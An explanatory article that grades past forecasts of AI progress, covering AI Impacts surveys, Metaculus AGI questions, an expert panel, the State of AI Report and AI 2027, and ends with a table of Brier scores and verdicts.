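DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, compared with 90 for the best student. The researchers also gave 2045 as the year by which AI would routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. The 2045 date already looks much too late, although finding a new theorem worth proving is harder than reaching a known answer.

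Forecasts that were too early are harder to identify, partly because the fitted curves cover only future years, so even a task that AI could already do received a future date. ChatGPT could write a simple sorting program in 2023, for example, but the forecast date for that task was still later than 2023. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks in a 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys. Researchers may have been too optimistic in 2016, or the dates may have moved only because each survey counted forward from the year it was taken. The forecast for the video game Angry Birds is a clearer miss. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to beat the best players on new levels in about three years, but people were still winning the annual contest in 2019.

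People can also disagree about when AI first managed a task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier attempt to grade these surveys, calls the work "hard and subjective".

The survey's most quoted result is its date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts asked others in the same survey about the automation of every *occupation*, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people understood them. The form of the answer also mattered. People who named a year for a given probability gave machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we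 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the answers requires further judgements.

A date this uncertain is more useful for showing how opinion has changed. It moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It was 2042 in another survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

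### Dates that moved both ways

The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions that anyone can enter. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against people trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car with a robot, and do well on exam and programming questions. The median forecast for when this will happen fell from about 2040 at the end of 2022 to about 2031 at the end of 2024. It rose to about 2033 during 2025 and was October 2032 in July 2026. An easier question about "weakly general AI", which doesn't require a robot, had a median of August 2028.

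Movement in both directions is a mildly good sign, because forecasters who expect their next revision to be earlier should move the date now. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' date for machine intelligence has moved earlier every time since 2016, which suggests that they have been slow to absorb the evidence. But neither question has resolved, so nobody can say which group was more accurate.

By 2025, forecasters had adjusted on narrower questions. In spring 2025, the median forecast of 15 people on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. This question was stricter than the tournament's because it required a publicly available model, and the models that reached gold in July were not yet open to the public. Even so, its forecasters clearly expected success soon.

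The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys superforecasters and a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to resemble those of a "technology of the century", which is close to the normal-technology camp's view. The panel's definition of AGI required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert's median year for it was 2050, while superforecasters gave 2047.

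The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, experts are repeating the mistake of 2022. However, benchmark scores can rise quickly without bringing AGI much closer.

The panel's 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 can't go into a Brier score as the probability of that outcome. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance, but according to a correction to its *Introducing LEAP*, they had estimated that 23% of the panel would choose it as the closest match to events. Someone could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to claim that it had.

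### A list and a scenario that their authors graded

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions each year and grades the previous year's. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a success rate of 48% counting only full hits. The 20 predictions from 2023 and 2024 did about the same, with ten hits, four partial hits and six misses. The predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is a good rate, which depends on how likely the predicted events were.

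In October 2024 the report correctly predicted that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, which DeepSeek-R1 did within months. It also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. Some of the report's grades for its own predictions look generous. It counted its 2023 prediction of an AI-generated top-ten song as a hit, citing a song released before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

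The *AI 2027* team also graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later put the figure nearer 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI matching the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the forecast pace, that would take 35 months and happen in early 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months and happen in late 2027. This calculation assumes a constant pace, while the scenario depends on progress speeding up. The team chose which measures to compare and how to combine them, so an outside grader might reach a different percentage.

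### Do the errors run one way?

The direction of the error depended on who was forecasting. Cautious generalists have tended to predict too little progress, and people who expect an intelligence explosion have tended to predict too much. The superforecasters and experts of 2022, and probably the researchers of 2023, underestimated progress on benchmarks, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. These records therefore seem to only partly support the popular view that forecasters are too slow on benchmarks and too fast on economic and political effects.

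The evidence on economic effects is more mixed. Forecasters often expected people to adopt AI faster than they did. Aschenbrenner's illustration of what Microsoft might earn from an AI add-on was 13 times too high, and the *State of AI Report* wrongly expected a big retailer to make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents by 2026. But forecasts of the money spent on AI were often too low. Financial analysts underestimated Nvidia's revenue and the technology companies' spending, and Anthropic's managers underestimated the company's sales.

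The *State of AI Report*'s categories allow a rough test. Of its 30 predictions from 2023 to 2025, six were about research and 24 were about other subjects, including business, policy and the media. Counting a partial hit as half, the research predictions scored 58% and the rest 54%. There were so few research predictions that lowering the grade of one would reverse the order. Scoring a list like this is also a poor way to detect forecasts that were too slow, because an event left off the list, such as AI agents attacking Hugging Face, can't count as a miss.

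Small samples are even less informative when their questions are related. If the tournament's four AI questions had been independent, the results would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Each number is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'. Language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading for largely the same reasons, so anyone who underestimated progress in one area probably underestimated it in all of them. If the four questions count as one piece of evidence, the experts' advantage is only between 2 and 4 to 1.

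Accuracy on short-term questions is also little evidence of who is right in the long run. In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar result in a later survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

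Forecasters who gave probabilities were not clearly more accurate about AI than the essayists. Aschenbrenner's prediction about GPQA was much better than the superforecasters' prediction about the Olympiad, but he wrote it almost two years later, after seeing GPT-4. The advantage of the numerical forecasts is that anyone can calculate how wrong they were.

### Scores and verdicts

| Forecast | Result on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
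|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Brier score 0.95 | AI reached gold in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022: 8.6% chance of the same | Brier score 0.84 | Less surprised, but still far too low |
| AI researchers, 2023: AI can build a payment site and improve an open model by 2028 | Probably right | Agents do similar or harder work, though nobody has reported a test of the exact wording |
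| AI researchers, 2023: machines do every task better and more cheaply by 2047 | Not yet due | The date also depends heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question |
| Metaculus: AGI in about 2032 | Not yet due | The median has moved both ways since 2023 |
| Expert panel, 2026: AGI in about 2050, if this century | Not yet due | The institute that runs the panel suspects that its experts are too cautious |
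| State of AI Report: 20 predictions from 2023 and 2024 | 10 right, 4 partly right, 6 wrong | These are its own grades, and at least one is generous |
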